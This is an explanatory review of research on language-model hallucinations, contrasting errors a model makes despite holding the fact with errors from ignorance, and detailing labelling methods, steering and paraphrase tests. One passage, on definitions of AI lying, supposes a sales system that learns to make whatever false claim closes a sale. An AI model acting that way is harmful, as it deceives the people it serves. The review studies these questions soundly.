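# Hallucinations despite knowledge and hallucinations from ignorance in language models

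## Two kinds of wrong answer and how they are studied

When a language model gives a factually wrong answer as if it were true, researchers call the answer a hallucination. Some hallucinations occur because the model never learned the fact. Others occur even though the model holds the right answer and gives it when someone words the question slightly differently. A model that lacks the fact needs an outside source or should decline to answer, while a model that holds it may need only a better prompt or a small change to its computation.

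Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, give an example of each kind of wrong answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model made by Meta. When they asked it for the national animal of Greenland after three sample questions with answers, it correctly answered "Polar bear". When they asked again after an instruction to be truthful, it answered "Arctic fox". The full text of the second prompt, which contained nothing false or misleading, appears in a follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025). It consists of a request for responses "that are truthful and meticulously accurate", one sample question about who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and the Greenland question.

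The other question was how many pipers there are in "The Twelve Days of Christmas", and the right answer is eleven. Llama answered "12 pipers" to the plain question and "12" when the prompt included false sample answers. It never gave the right answer in six attempts at the plain question. Simhi and colleagues classify the Greenland error as a hallucination despite knowledge (HK+) and the pipers error as a hallucination from ignorance (HK−).

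### Basic terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so answers can differ from run to run. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ, and lower values make the most probable token more likely to be picked. The six attempts at the pipers question were one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5.

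The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is information stored in those weights rather than supplied by a user in the prompt. Researchers usually study it through closed-book question answering, in which the model answers factual questions without documents or search. Many of the questions come from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two public datasets with known answers.

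A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers to produce its output probabilities. At each layer, it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token, called the token's hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the answer is wrong. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the model's internal values at the last token of a question to predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would answer correctly. The best accuracy exceeded 85% in most of their set-ups. Their labels covered only questions that a model got consistently right or consistently wrong, which makes the task easier than if questions with inconsistent answers were included. In steering, researchers add a vector to the hidden states while the model runs to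 change its output.

A detector's accuracy depends on the cut-off between "right" and "wrong" and on the share of wrong answers in the test set. Many studies therefore report the detector's AUROC (the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

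### How the distinction took shape

An early version comes from a paper on policy and philosophy. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, defined three properties of a system that makes statements:

- Truthful: if it states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if it states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if it believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest (it says only what it believes) and undeluded (it believes only what is true) must be truthful. Every false statement therefore involves a failure of honesty or a false belief. Evans and colleagues wanted standards that outsiders could enforce. They recommended truthfulness as the target because a checker can compare a statement with the world without deciding what the system believes. They thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. They also worried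 that rewarding honesty alone would give a system an incentive to believe convenient falsehoods.

The 2025 follow-up by Simhi's group cites this scheme as the one most similar to its own and describes hallucinations despite knowledge as "dishonest". The two categories match only loosely, because a guess made without any information is also dishonest by the 2021 definition, since the model states something it does not believe.

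Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by treating knowledge and honesty as separate questions, which gives four states. In state 1 the model has the knowledge and expresses it. In state 2 it has the knowledge but fails to express it. In state 3 it lacks the knowledge and admits this, and in state 4 it lacks the knowledge and makes something up. States 2 and 4 are both hallucination. They suggested several causes for state 2, including the decoding method and "snowballing", in which one error leads the model to produce further errors consistent with it. In their account, retrieved documents can move a model from state 3 or 4 to state 1, whereas changing the hidden states or the decoding can help only in state 2, because the model must already have the knowledge.

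A few months later, *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) introduced the acronym WACK, for a wrong answer despite having correct knowledge. It argued that a benchmark should contain only such cases, because a remedy could fix only these without outside information. It also proposed building a separate benchmark for each model. In October 2024, Simhi and colleagues kept the acronym, restored errors from ignorance as a separate class, and named the two classes HK+ and HK−. The letters stand for hallucination and knowledge, and the sign shows whether the model has the knowledge.

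Researchers now widely regard this distinction as worth making. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked 24 first authors of hallucination papers at major conferences which dimensions matter most for sorting hallucinations. Nineteen (79%) chose knowledge availability, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. This was the most common choice, followed by the causal origin of the error at 75%. Kim and colleagues write that respondents "ranked" knowledge availability as most important, but respondents could tick as many options as they liked, so 79% is the share who think it matters, not the share who would put it first. Published papers don't always test for the distinction. Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. About 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of those (11% of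 the 91) had never tested whether the error would disappear under another wording or decoding setting.

### Competing vocabularies

Other groups have made similar distinctions under other names. Kim and colleagues call a wrong answer a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question corrects it. The term comes from psychology, where the standard example is that people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues call a wrong answer a confabulation if no tested rewording corrects it. This is a clinical term for the false narratives with which some patients fill gaps in memory.

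Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, also borrow from the study of human memory, and separate a failure to encode a fact from a failure to recall it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, ask whether a wrong answer comes from a spurious association the model has learned or has little basis in its weights. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) contrasts ignorance with "knowledge-deployment failure", in which a model knows each relevant fact separately but fails to answer a question that requires combining them.

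| Source | Nearest term for an error despite knowledge | Nearest term for an error from ignorance | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | HK+ | HK− | Whether all or none of six answers to a plain prompt are right; HK+ also requires a wrong answer under a changed prompt |
| Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Whether any rewording, instruction or decoding setting brings out the right answer |
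| Calderon and colleagues | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Whether the model can reproduce the fact in its original context when it cannot reliably answer ordinary questions about it |
| Cheang and colleagues | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination | How strongly the wrong answer depends on what the model has learned about the subject |
| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Knowledge-deployment failure | Ignorance | Whether the model answers correctly about each needed fact on its own |

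The rows overlap but are not equivalent, so the same error can fall in different columns in different rows. Suppose a model can complete a sentence from an encyclopedia article when it sees the preceding paragraph, but gets every ordinary question about the same fact wrong. Calderon and colleagues count this as a recall failure, which means the model has stored the fact. Kim and colleagues allow no added context in their test, so they would call the error a confabulation. The six-answer test would classify it as ignorance.

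Studies would also differ in how they classify a question that a model gets right under one rewording in ten. One right answer is enough for it to count as a semantic illusion. Simhi and colleagues credit the model with knowing a fact only if it answers correctly six times out of six, so they would probably classify the question as ignorance or exclude it.

The terms of Cheang and colleagues fit the table least well, because an associated hallucination does not require the model to hold the right answer. The pipers error may be an example. Twelve is the number of drummers in the song, and the word is also in the title. If either association produced the answer "12", the error is an associated hallucination, even though the six-answer test classifies it as ignorance.

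### Why every label depends on a test

Nobody can read the facts a model holds directly from its weights. Simhi and colleagues concede this in *HACK*, and add that it is unclear whether existing methods capture what a model has encoded. Calderon and colleagues avoid methods that inspect hidden states, partly because the makers of leading commercial models do not give access to them and partly because researchers still dispute what such methods measure. Researchers are left to measure knowledge through behaviour, by asking the model questions and counting its correct answers.

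In such a test, a right answer is fairly good evidence that the model holds the fact, although a lucky guess or an inference from other facts can also produce one. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the fact is missing, since another prompt might have brought it out. Kim and colleagues classify a wrong answer as a semantic illusion if at least one tested condition produces a right one, and it can be a confabulation only if every tested condition produces a wrong one. Adding conditions can therefore turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Their count of confabulations is an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach, and it tends to shrink as experimenters test more conditions. The error about the pipers may not come from ignorance either, because all six attempts used the same question, and a request to recite the verse for the eleventh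 day might have produced the right number.

Knowledge is also a matter of degree. Simhi and colleagues describe a spectrum of how strongly a model associates a question with its right answer, from almost not at all to very strongly, and they study only the two ends. Few questions seem to fall between those ends on their test. *HACK* reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 66.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly all six times and 30.6% none of the six times, which leaves 3.4% in between. On Natural Questions, the shares were 30.8%, 64.4% and 4.8%.

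Kim and colleagues instead varied the wording, giving a Llama model of the same size 30 paraphrases of each question. Among the questions it first got wrong and then got right at least once, the model answered the median question correctly in only 13% of the paraphrases. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the figure was 17%. These questions are harder than typical TriviaQA questions, so the results do not contradict the earlier ones. They do suggest that fewer questions seem to fall between always wrong and always right when a single wording is repeated than when the wording varies.

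A researcher's choice of cutoff between correct and incorrect answers can also fix the result in advance. Liang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it scored above the 65th percentile and as incorrect if it scored below the 35th. About a third of the answers would therefore count as correct regardless of how much the model knew.

### Lying, and contradicting a document

Whether a model that holds the right answer but gives a wrong one is lying depends on how lying is defined. A human lie is an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. Evans and colleagues wanted a definition that would work for systems without clear beliefs or intentions, so they defined an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. They also sketch a test that uses many imagined nearby situations in which the facts, or what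 the speaker has learned, are different. A lie would vary with the speaker's interest across those situations and hardly vary with the facts.

"Arctic fox" does not look like a lie on this definition, because the answer served no evident purpose and the prompt included a request for accuracy. Lying in this sense also doesn't require knowledge of the truth. A sales system could learn to make whatever claim closes the sale without ever holding the correct one. The tests of knowledge described here address only whether a model holds a fact, which is a separate question from whether something has selected its falsehoods for their effects. *HACK* uses "dishonest" to mean a mismatch between answer and knowledge, with no claim about motive.

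"Hallucination" also has an older meaning. In early work on summarisation and similar tasks, it meant text that was unfaithful to a document the model had been given. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 21% still define it that way, while 40% mean any factual error and 35% mean a confident or plausible one. A summary can be unfaithful but correct if it adds a true fact missing from the article, or faithful but wrong if it repeats the article's mistake. The distinction between knowledge and ignorance can also be applied to work with documents, and *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* covers such an "open-book" setting as well as the closed-book one. In the open-book setting, the relevant knowledge is in the prompt, where anyone can read it, whereas in closed-book question answering it is in the weights and the experimenter has to infer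 it from the answers.

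## Finding errors on known facts by changing the prompt

To collect errors on known facts, Simhi and colleagues ask a model each question several times in a plain format and keep the questions it always answers correctly. They then put different text before those questions and look for wrong answers. This procedure is called WACK, and *HACK* repeats it with some new prompts.

### Testing what the model knows

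Simhi and colleagues used about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions, keeping only those with answers of five tokens or fewer so that a program could check the answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B. All three are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

A base model needs examples of the format it should follow, so the prompt starts with three sample questions and their right answers (the capital of France is Paris, for example) and ends with the target question and the word "answer:". The model generates six continuations of at most five tokens each, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

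A program then looks for the listed answer in each of the six replies. Simhi and colleagues call this exact match, but the reply may contain other words. When asked what type of creature a seriema is, Mistral replied "A bird", which counted as right although the listed answer is "Bird".

Simhi and colleagues count a question as known if all six replies are right and as unknown if none is. They immediately label the model's error on an unknown question HK−. They set aside the few questions with one to five right replies. Their earlier paper, *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, used a looser rule that counted a question as known if at least four of five samples were right.

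### Asking again with a different prompt

Each known question then goes back to the model in a changed prompt, and this time the label depends on a single greedy answer. The label is "factually correct" if that answer contains the listed one, and HK+ if it doesn't. Together, the two papers use five kinds of prompt.

| Setting | Text in front of the question | Sample questions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
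| Truthful | One of ten instructions to be accurate, such as "Offer information that is fully correct and factual" | One, with a true answer |
| Persona | One of ten requests in the voice of a character, such as an Australian who begins "Crikey, these are some tough nuts to crack" | One, with a true answer |
| Alice-Bob | A story in which Alice quizzes Bob, the weaker student, who needs only two right answers out of four to pass | One, with a true answer |
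| Snowballing | None | Three, with false answers |
| Realistic (*HACK* only) | One of ten everyday requests or instructions, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?" | One, with a true answer |

The Alice-Bob story puts mild pressure on the model to do badly. It implies that Bob is not clever, says that guessing is better than not answering, and includes deliberate misspellings such as "acheive".

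For snowballing, a harsher setting, Simhi and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 false question-and-answer pairs and put three of them, picked at random, before each question. Most are plainly false, such as that Jane Austen wrote *Romeo and Juliet* or that the Second World War ended in 1939. A few are barely false, such as a speed of light of 300,000 kilometres per second, which is the usual rounding.

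After a prompt with three false answers, Mistral gave English as the official spoken language of China and red as the colour of the stars on the American flag. A fourth false answer is a reasonable continuation of such a prompt, so the model may have been continuing the list rather than failing to produce a fact. This reading is even more plausible for the April 2024 version, because its false-answer prompts used the words "wrong answer" in place of "answer". Simhi and colleagues defend Snowballing by arguing that users make mistakes, and that a model's own earlier mistakes stay in the conversation and can mislead it later.

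*HACK* drops Snowballing and adds the Realistic prompts to show that errors on known facts also occur without such provocation. One of the new prompts, in which a user needs help with "a big school project", first appeared in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a paper on confident errors by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025). They chose their prompts before running the experiments and found in early trials that many different prompts produced errors on known facts.

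To check whether the Realistic prompts push a model towards any answer, Simhi's group asked four graduate students to rate prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The Realistic prompts averaged 2.56, which is not entirely neutral but is less leading than the 3.60 average for jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. Prompts that gave the model a role, such as a reporter or a historian, averaged 2.33.

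### One question from start to label

One TriviaQA question asks which ocean the Java Trench is part of. In the plain format, Mistral correctly answered "Indian Ocean" in all six replies, so the question counted as known.

In the Truthful setting, the prompt began with "Generate replies that are entirely grounded in facts and precision". A sample question about the number of continents followed, with its answer, 7, and then the question about the trench. Mistral answered "Pacific Ocean". The words "Indian Ocean" did not appear, so the label was HK+.

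If Mistral had answered "Indian Ocean" again, the label would have been "factually correct". If it had never given that answer in the plain format, the label would have been HK− and the question would not have reached the second stage. Mistral received the HK− label on a question about which insect suffers from Isle of Wight disease, where it answered "The Whitefly" instead of the bee.

A known question gets a separate label in each setting, so the Java Trench question could be HK+ for Mistral in the Truthful setting and "factually correct" in the Persona setting.

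### Why each model needs its own dataset

Models differ in what they know and in which known facts they get wrong. Simhi and colleagues measure the overlap between two models with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two models each know the answers to 100 questions and 80 of those questions are shared, 120 questions appear in at least one set, and the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. For known questions, *HACK* reports similarities of around 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

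The overlap in HK+ errors is much lower, but the published figures are hard to compare. All of them are for questions that both models know. The first version of the 2024 paper gives 0.8 to 0.95 and describes the models' errors as mostly similar. A revised version gives 0.1 to 0.36, and *HACK* gives 0.09 to 0.16.

The first range probably counts questions that both models got right as agreement. For example, if two models each get 5% of their shared questions wrong and have no errors in common, they still agree on 90% of the questions.

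*HACK* describes the denominator as all the questions that both models know, but it most likely divided by the number of questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, which is the usual Jaccard similarity. On TriviaQA, the models got only about 4 to 6% of known questions wrong. Even if two models made exactly the same errors, dividing by all the known questions would give no more than about 0.07, which is less than the lowest figure reported. A footnote adds that the denominator always contains at least a few hundred questions, an odd remark if it contained the many thousands that both models know. If *HACK* did use Jaccard similarity, the revised range of 0.1 to 0.36 looks comparable, and its higher values probably come from Snowballing, which *HACK* left out.

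On this reading, two models with equally many errors share about 28% of them at a similarity of 0.16, and about 17% at 0.09. Both figures are higher than chance would produce. If each model got a random 5% of their shared questions wrong, the similarity would be about 0.03, and at 10% it would be about 0.05. Some questions therefore seem to be risky for several models, but most errors are specific to one model. A list of the known facts that Llama gets wrong would be a poor test for Mistral, because Mistral would answer many of the questions correctly and would lack the knowledge to answer some of the others, so researchers have to run both stages again for every model.

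The errors also change with the prompt. For a single model, *HACK* reports similarities of 0.29 to 0.47 between the HK+ errors in two different settings. It defines this similarity as the number of errors the settings share divided by the number found in either setting. Simhi and colleagues found a similar range, 30% to 50%, between the school-project and Alice-Bob prompts. If two settings produce equally many errors, a similarity of 0.29 means that 45% of the errors in one also occur in the other, and 0.47 means that 64% do. An HK+ label therefore applies to a combination of question, model and prompt. Simhi and colleagues still treat the settings as interchangeable for studying HK+, because a probe trained on errors from one setting also detects errors from the others.

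### How reliable the labels are

A model that gives six right answers may still sometimes answer wrongly. If a model gives the right answer in 90% of samples, the chance that five samples are all right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. Also requiring a correct greedy answer adds little protection, because an answer that appears in 90% of samples is nearly always the greedy answer. Similarly, a question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a 0.59 chance of producing five wrong samples and being counted as unknown. The looser rule of April 2024 would have counted the 90% question as known with a probability of 0.92.

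The number of questions that Simhi and colleagues set aside limits how many less firmly known facts could have passed their test. For Llama on TriviaQA, 816 questions had between one and five right answers. If Llama gets all questions of this kind right 90% of the time, there would be about 2,000 of them, and about 1,200 would have passed. That is a small part of the 15,829 questions that Llama passed. However, the Truthful setting produced only 842 HK+ errors from those questions, so in principle all of the errors could concern facts that Llama knows less firmly. The data don't show that they do, and a model that is right nine times out of ten does know the fact in the ordinary sense. Even so, some of the questions that pass may be well short of the strong end of the spectrum. Fifty more samples for each HK+ question would settle this with little compute, since Llama would answer a question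 with a 90% success rate correctly all fifty times only about once in 200 trials.

Simhi and colleagues checked whether their settings mattered. They used 1,000 TriviaQA questions and eight versions of the knowledge test, varying the sample questions, the temperature, or the number or length of replies. On average, two versions gave the same label to 92 to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The lowest agreement, about 80%, came with a version that had no sample questions. They acknowledge that this check measures consistency, not accuracy.

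The knowledge test includes three sample questions, while the Truthful, Persona, Alice-Bob and Realistic prompts include only one. When a model gets a known question wrong in one of these settings, the cause may be the added text or the loss of two examples. A prompt with one true example and no added text would separate the two effects. Snowballing, the setting that looks least like ordinary use, avoids the problem because it uses the same three sample questions as the knowledge test and changes only their answers.

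Exact match can also produce false HK+ labels. A model that passed the knowledge test gave the listed wording six times, but a chattier prompt may lead it to use a synonym or use up its five tokens on an introduction. The program would then record an error even though the output contained nothing false. *HACK* reports a manual check of forty randomly chosen answers that the program had classed as hallucinations, of which only one was essentially right.

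One in forty is 2.5%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 13%. It is also unclear how many of the forty were HK+ errors. HK− errors are much more common, so if the forty came from both groups in proportion, only about four would have been HK+ errors for Llama on TriviaQA.

For a later part of *HACK*, on confident errors, the researchers included models trained to follow instructions and allowed ten tokens per answer. Exact match was too crude for these replies, because some contained no answer and others gave the right one in slightly different words. The researchers therefore removed any supposed error that contained a synonym of the right answer, shared more than half its words with it, or differed from it by only a letter or two. These and similar filters removed 10% to 45% of the hallucinations. The researchers call the filters very harsh, so many of the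 removed cases were probably real errors. The dataset of HK+ and HK− errors described here did not go through these filters.

### Checking the labels by steering

All these checks compare answers with other answers. Simhi and colleagues wanted a check that did not depend only on what the model writes, so they used steering. Steering supplies no documents or facts, so if the labels are right, it should correct many HK+ errors, where the model holds the answer, and hardly any HK− errors, where it does not.

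The researchers took the hidden states at the last token of each answer and averaged them separately for right answers and for hallucinations. The difference between the two averages is a vector that points from typical wrong answers towards typical right ones. They multiplied it by five and added it to the output of 48 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They tested this on questions they had not used to compute the vector. In every model and setting, adding the vector corrected a larger share of the errors made despite knowledge (HK+) than of the errors made from ignorance (HK−), which the researchers regard as strong validation of their labels.

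The idea that steering adds no knowledge goes back to *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, and *HACK* uses it to test whether a dataset has separated known facts from unknown ones. The labels in *HACK* come only from the model's answers, and steering could have worked equally well on both kinds of error, so the test is not circular. But the result is evidence about knowledge only if steering does in fact add none.

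The steering vector probably doesn't supply individual facts. The researchers computed it from a few hundred other questions and added the same vector to every question, so it can hardly contain the location of the Java Trench. Steering could still produce right answers that the model doesn't know. For instance, if it made a model favour better-known answers, some guesses would become right by luck, especially when a question has few plausible answers, as with oceans or colours. Steering did correct a few per cent of the HK− errors. Some of these corrections may be lucky guesses, and others may be facts that the model knew but the six-answer test missed.

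Even if steering works only when a model holds the fact, a failed correction does not show that the fact is missing. Steering corrected fewer than a quarter of the HK+ errors in every setting, although the model had, by definition, answered all of those questions correctly six times. Steering's failure on most HK− errors is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks those facts.

HK+ errors may also be easier to correct because the procedure selects questions on which changing the prompt was enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The right answer is probably still almost as likely as the wrong one, so almost any disturbance might bring it back. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from disturbance alone.

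Another weakness of the comparison is that the two kinds of error received different vectors. The researchers derived the HK+ vector by comparing right and wrong answers to known questions. They derived the HK− vector by comparing right answers to known questions with wrong answers to unknown ones. The HK− vector may therefore partly reflect how familiar the subject is, which may make it worse at correcting errors. Applying the HK+ vector to the HK− errors would be a fairer test.

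## Finding recoverable errors by rewording the question

Simhi and colleagues look for prompts that turn a model's right answers into wrong ones, whereas Kim and colleagues start from a wrong answer and look for an equivalent prompt that corrects it. If they find one, they conclude that the model could reach the fact without outside help.

The method allows three kinds of change: paraphrasing the question, changing the instruction before it, and changing the decoding setting. No change may hint at the answer. For the pipers question, "What number of pipers does 'The Twelve Days of Christmas' mention?" would be acceptable, but a question about the pipers who arrive on the eleventh day would not, because the day gives away the number.

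### The three labels

Each combination of paraphrase, instruction and decoding setting is one test condition. Under each condition, the model's answer is correct, hedged ("I don't know", for example) or wrong without a hedge. If the model answers the original prompt correctly, there is no error to label. Otherwise the question gets exactly one of three labels, where c stands for any condition, including the original prompt:

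- Semantic illusion: there is at least one c under which the answer is correct.
- Expressed uncertainty: the answer is correct under no c, and there is at least one c under which the model hedges.
- Confabulation: for every c, the answer is wrong and unhedged.

The label therefore depends on whether any answer is right and, if none is, on whether any answer is a hedge, regardless of how many confident errors the model makes. A model could name the wrong author in every condition but one, say "I don't know" in the last, and be labeled as expressing uncertainty. Kim and colleagues do not count this case as a hallucination because they reserve the word for confident errors.

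Their formal rule does not quite match this definition. It requires only that the first answer not be correct, so a model that first says "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase correctly has produced a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination even though the first answer asserted nothing false. The paper also defines hedging in two ways. The main text includes low-confidence answers such as "I am not sure but maybe", whereas the appendix counts only explicit refusals and answers to which the model assigns a confidence score of zero. Under the appendix's definition, a guess that the model rates at 5% would be unhedged.

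### How other papers use the words

Kim and colleagues separate hedged answers from hallucinations because they think most research mixes the two. They audited 91 papers from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 32 define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

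The audit also understates how often researchers turn to outside knowledge without trying another prompt. It reports that 15% of papers conclude that models need new knowledge and that 11% do so without testing other prompts, but these figures count only the 31 papers that passed two earlier filters on how they treat hallucination and uncertainty. In the paper's full listing, 48 of the 91 papers are in the "needs knowledge" group, and 41 of those had not tested other prompts. Both categories are broad, since "needs knowledge" includes papers that partly reduced errors without new knowledge, and "not tested" includes papers to which the question did not apply.

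Some other work uses "confabulation" in an almost opposite sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, ending in "C", and sometimes a wrong one, ending in "D". Under Kim and colleagues' definitions, a wrong first answer to that question would be a semantic illusion, because the model also gives the right answer.

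### The experiment

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions with short, unambiguous answers. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions built to test what models know. An AI model wrote 30 paraphrases of each question, and the researchers checked the paraphrases for equivalent meaning and for hints.

Three of the instructions ask only for a short answer (for example, "Return a concise answer only. No explanation."). A fourth asks for the most likely answer but adds "If uncertain, say: I don't know". The researchers label every question twice, once without the fourth instruction and once with it.

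One of the five decoding settings is greedy. The other four use a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 and sample only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to 80% or 95%. Combining the five settings with 30 paraphrases and three instructions gives 450 conditions per question, or 600 with the fourth instruction.

Few researchers would want to run 450 conditions for every question, so Kim and colleagues checked how many paraphrases they needed. They drew smaller sets from the 30 paraphrases and compared the resulting labels with those from the full pool using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa reached about 0.8 at around ten paraphrases. They therefore recommend using about ten, with greedy or low-temperature decoding, and ask researchers to publish the curve that shows whether their own labels have settled.

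Some of this agreement is guaranteed because the ten paraphrases come from the same pool of 30, so a semantic illusion found with ten remains one with 30. The smaller set can go wrong only by missing a right answer or a hedge. For Llama, the median semantic illusion had a success rate of 0.13, or about four paraphrases in 30, and a random ten would miss all four 18% of the time. For Gemma, the median was 0.17, or about five in 30, and a random ten would miss all five 11% of the time. Ten paraphrases are therefore enough for the typical semantic illusion, but if only one paraphrase in 30 works, a random ten will miss it two times out of three.

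The labels were also fairly stable under random sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama produced exactly the same text across conditions only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Like the consistency check that Simhi and colleagues ran on their six-answer test, this result is evidence that the procedure gives repeatable labels, but it doesn't show that a semantic illusion always involves a fact the model holds.

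### What the confabulation rate can bound

Trying more wordings can reclassify an error from a confabulation to a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a later failure does not cancel an earlier success. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach.

This holds only if the new conditions don't turn confabulations into expressed uncertainty, and the fourth instruction often did that. With ten paraphrases, adding that instruction cut confabulations from 36% of the errors to 4%, while semantic illusions barely changed. The 4% is not an upper bound on inaccessible facts, because the model expressed uncertainty on another 32% of the questions and never answered them correctly. The sum of confabulations and expressed uncertainty is a safer bound. It was 38% without the fourth instruction and 36% with it.

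Even the sum is a bound only if the model could recall the fact whenever it answered correctly. A lucky guess invalidates the bound, because it removes a question from the total although the model doesn't know the answer.

### Lucky guesses

If a model that doesn't know a fact has a 5% chance of guessing it under each wording, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 79% in 30. With 30 tries, a rule that accepts any success would therefore classify most of these unknown facts as semantic illusions. The problem is worse in the full design, which collects 450 answers per question. If all 450 were independent, even a 1% chance per answer would give a 99% chance of at least one success.

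The guesses are not independent. A model that guesses "Pacific Ocean" under one wording will probably guess it under most others, and lowering the temperature makes repetition more likely. The real chance of a lucky success is therefore lower than these figures, but we can't tell how much lower without knowing how strongly the guesses are correlated.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) defend the any-success rule. They tested 13 models on paraphrased questions with deterministic decoding, and they treat one right answer as strong evidence of knowledge because the model writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a list. Someone who knows only that the capital of France is a city would still have to guess among thousands of cities.

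The argument works well for the capital of France but badly for the pipers. A model that knows the song but not the verse only has to choose among the numbers from one to twelve. If each number were equally likely on every try, and the tries were independent, the model would say "eleven" at least once in ten tries 58% of the time, and at least once in 30 tries 93% of the time. Many trivia questions also have few plausible answers, because they ask for a colour, an ocean, a decade or a small number. Even when the answer is a city, models don't guess evenly among all the cities in the world, because the question lets them rule out most of them.

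The rule also greatly changes how much a model appears to know. In the SimpleQA results of Faghih and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38% of the questions correctly in their original wording, 49% under at least one wording, and only 25% under all of them. Of the questions each model missed in the original wording, GPT-4.1 got 20.4% right under some paraphrase and Llama 3.1 8B got 1.7%. Much of that gap must come from GPT-4.1 knowing more, but Llama also declined to answer 96% of the questions in their original wording, against 12% for GPT-4.1. A model that rarely answers has few chances to show what it knows or to be right by luck.

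Kim and colleagues also tested whether the paraphrases leak the answer. They compared the log-probability of the right answer after a paraphrase and after the original question. The difference was centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the typical paraphrase did not make the right answer more likely. They add that only the semantic illusions were ever answered correctly, but that is true by definition.

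This is good evidence against leaked hints, at least on average. Only a small minority of the paraphrases succeeded, so those could still have made the right answer more likely without changing the average much. The evidence also doesn't rule out luck. A model can guess correctly without a hint, so chance remains one possible explanation when an answer changes from wrong to right.

The median success rates are more useful here. Suppose every semantic illusion were a lucky guess with a 5% chance of success per wording. Among questions with at least one success in 30, the median would be two successes, and only about 8% of questions would have four or more. The observed medians of about four for Llama and five for Gemma are too high for a 5% guessing rate, but a higher rate could produce them. A model that picked at random among six to eight equally plausible answers would be right 13% to 17%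 of the time. Also, about half of the semantic illusions have success rates below the median, and one or two successes in 30 are hard to distinguish from luck.

The labels changed little as paraphrases were added, which is also evidence against luck as a general explanation. If each paraphrase of an unknown question had a 5% chance of a lucky correct answer, the share of these questions reassigned from confabulation to semantic illusion should roughly double between ten and 30 paraphrases. Kim and colleagues report that reassignment rose only from 18% to 24% over their whole range of set sizes. However, luck on a minority of easily guessed questions would also fit that pattern, because those questions would be reassigned early and the rest hardly ever.

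In a multiple-choice test, researchers can correct for guessing directly. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest with a chance c of success, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c. In an example from *CLADE* (2026), a paper on answering questions from incomplete documents, a small Qwen model chose the disease linked to a drug from five options, so c was 20%. The model scored 25.1% on facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not name, so k = (0.251 − 0.200)/(1 − 0.200), or about 6%. To apply this correction to open questions, researchers would need a value of c for each one, and c depends on which answers the model is likely to guess.

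Counting the wrong answers could help show whether a model that sometimes answers correctly knows the fact or is guessing. Suppose the right answer is "eleven". If it turns up in four of 30 wordings and "ten", "nine" and "eight" turn up about as often, the model is probably guessing. If "eleven" is much more common than every alternative except one dominant error, the model probably knows the fact. Another check is whether the model can recognise the right answer among its own samples. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models hold but do not express, drew 1,000 answers to each question and found that the samples often contained a right answer that the study's scoring methods failed to pick out. It suggests that the model may have guessed these answers rather than known them.

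### One question, two labels

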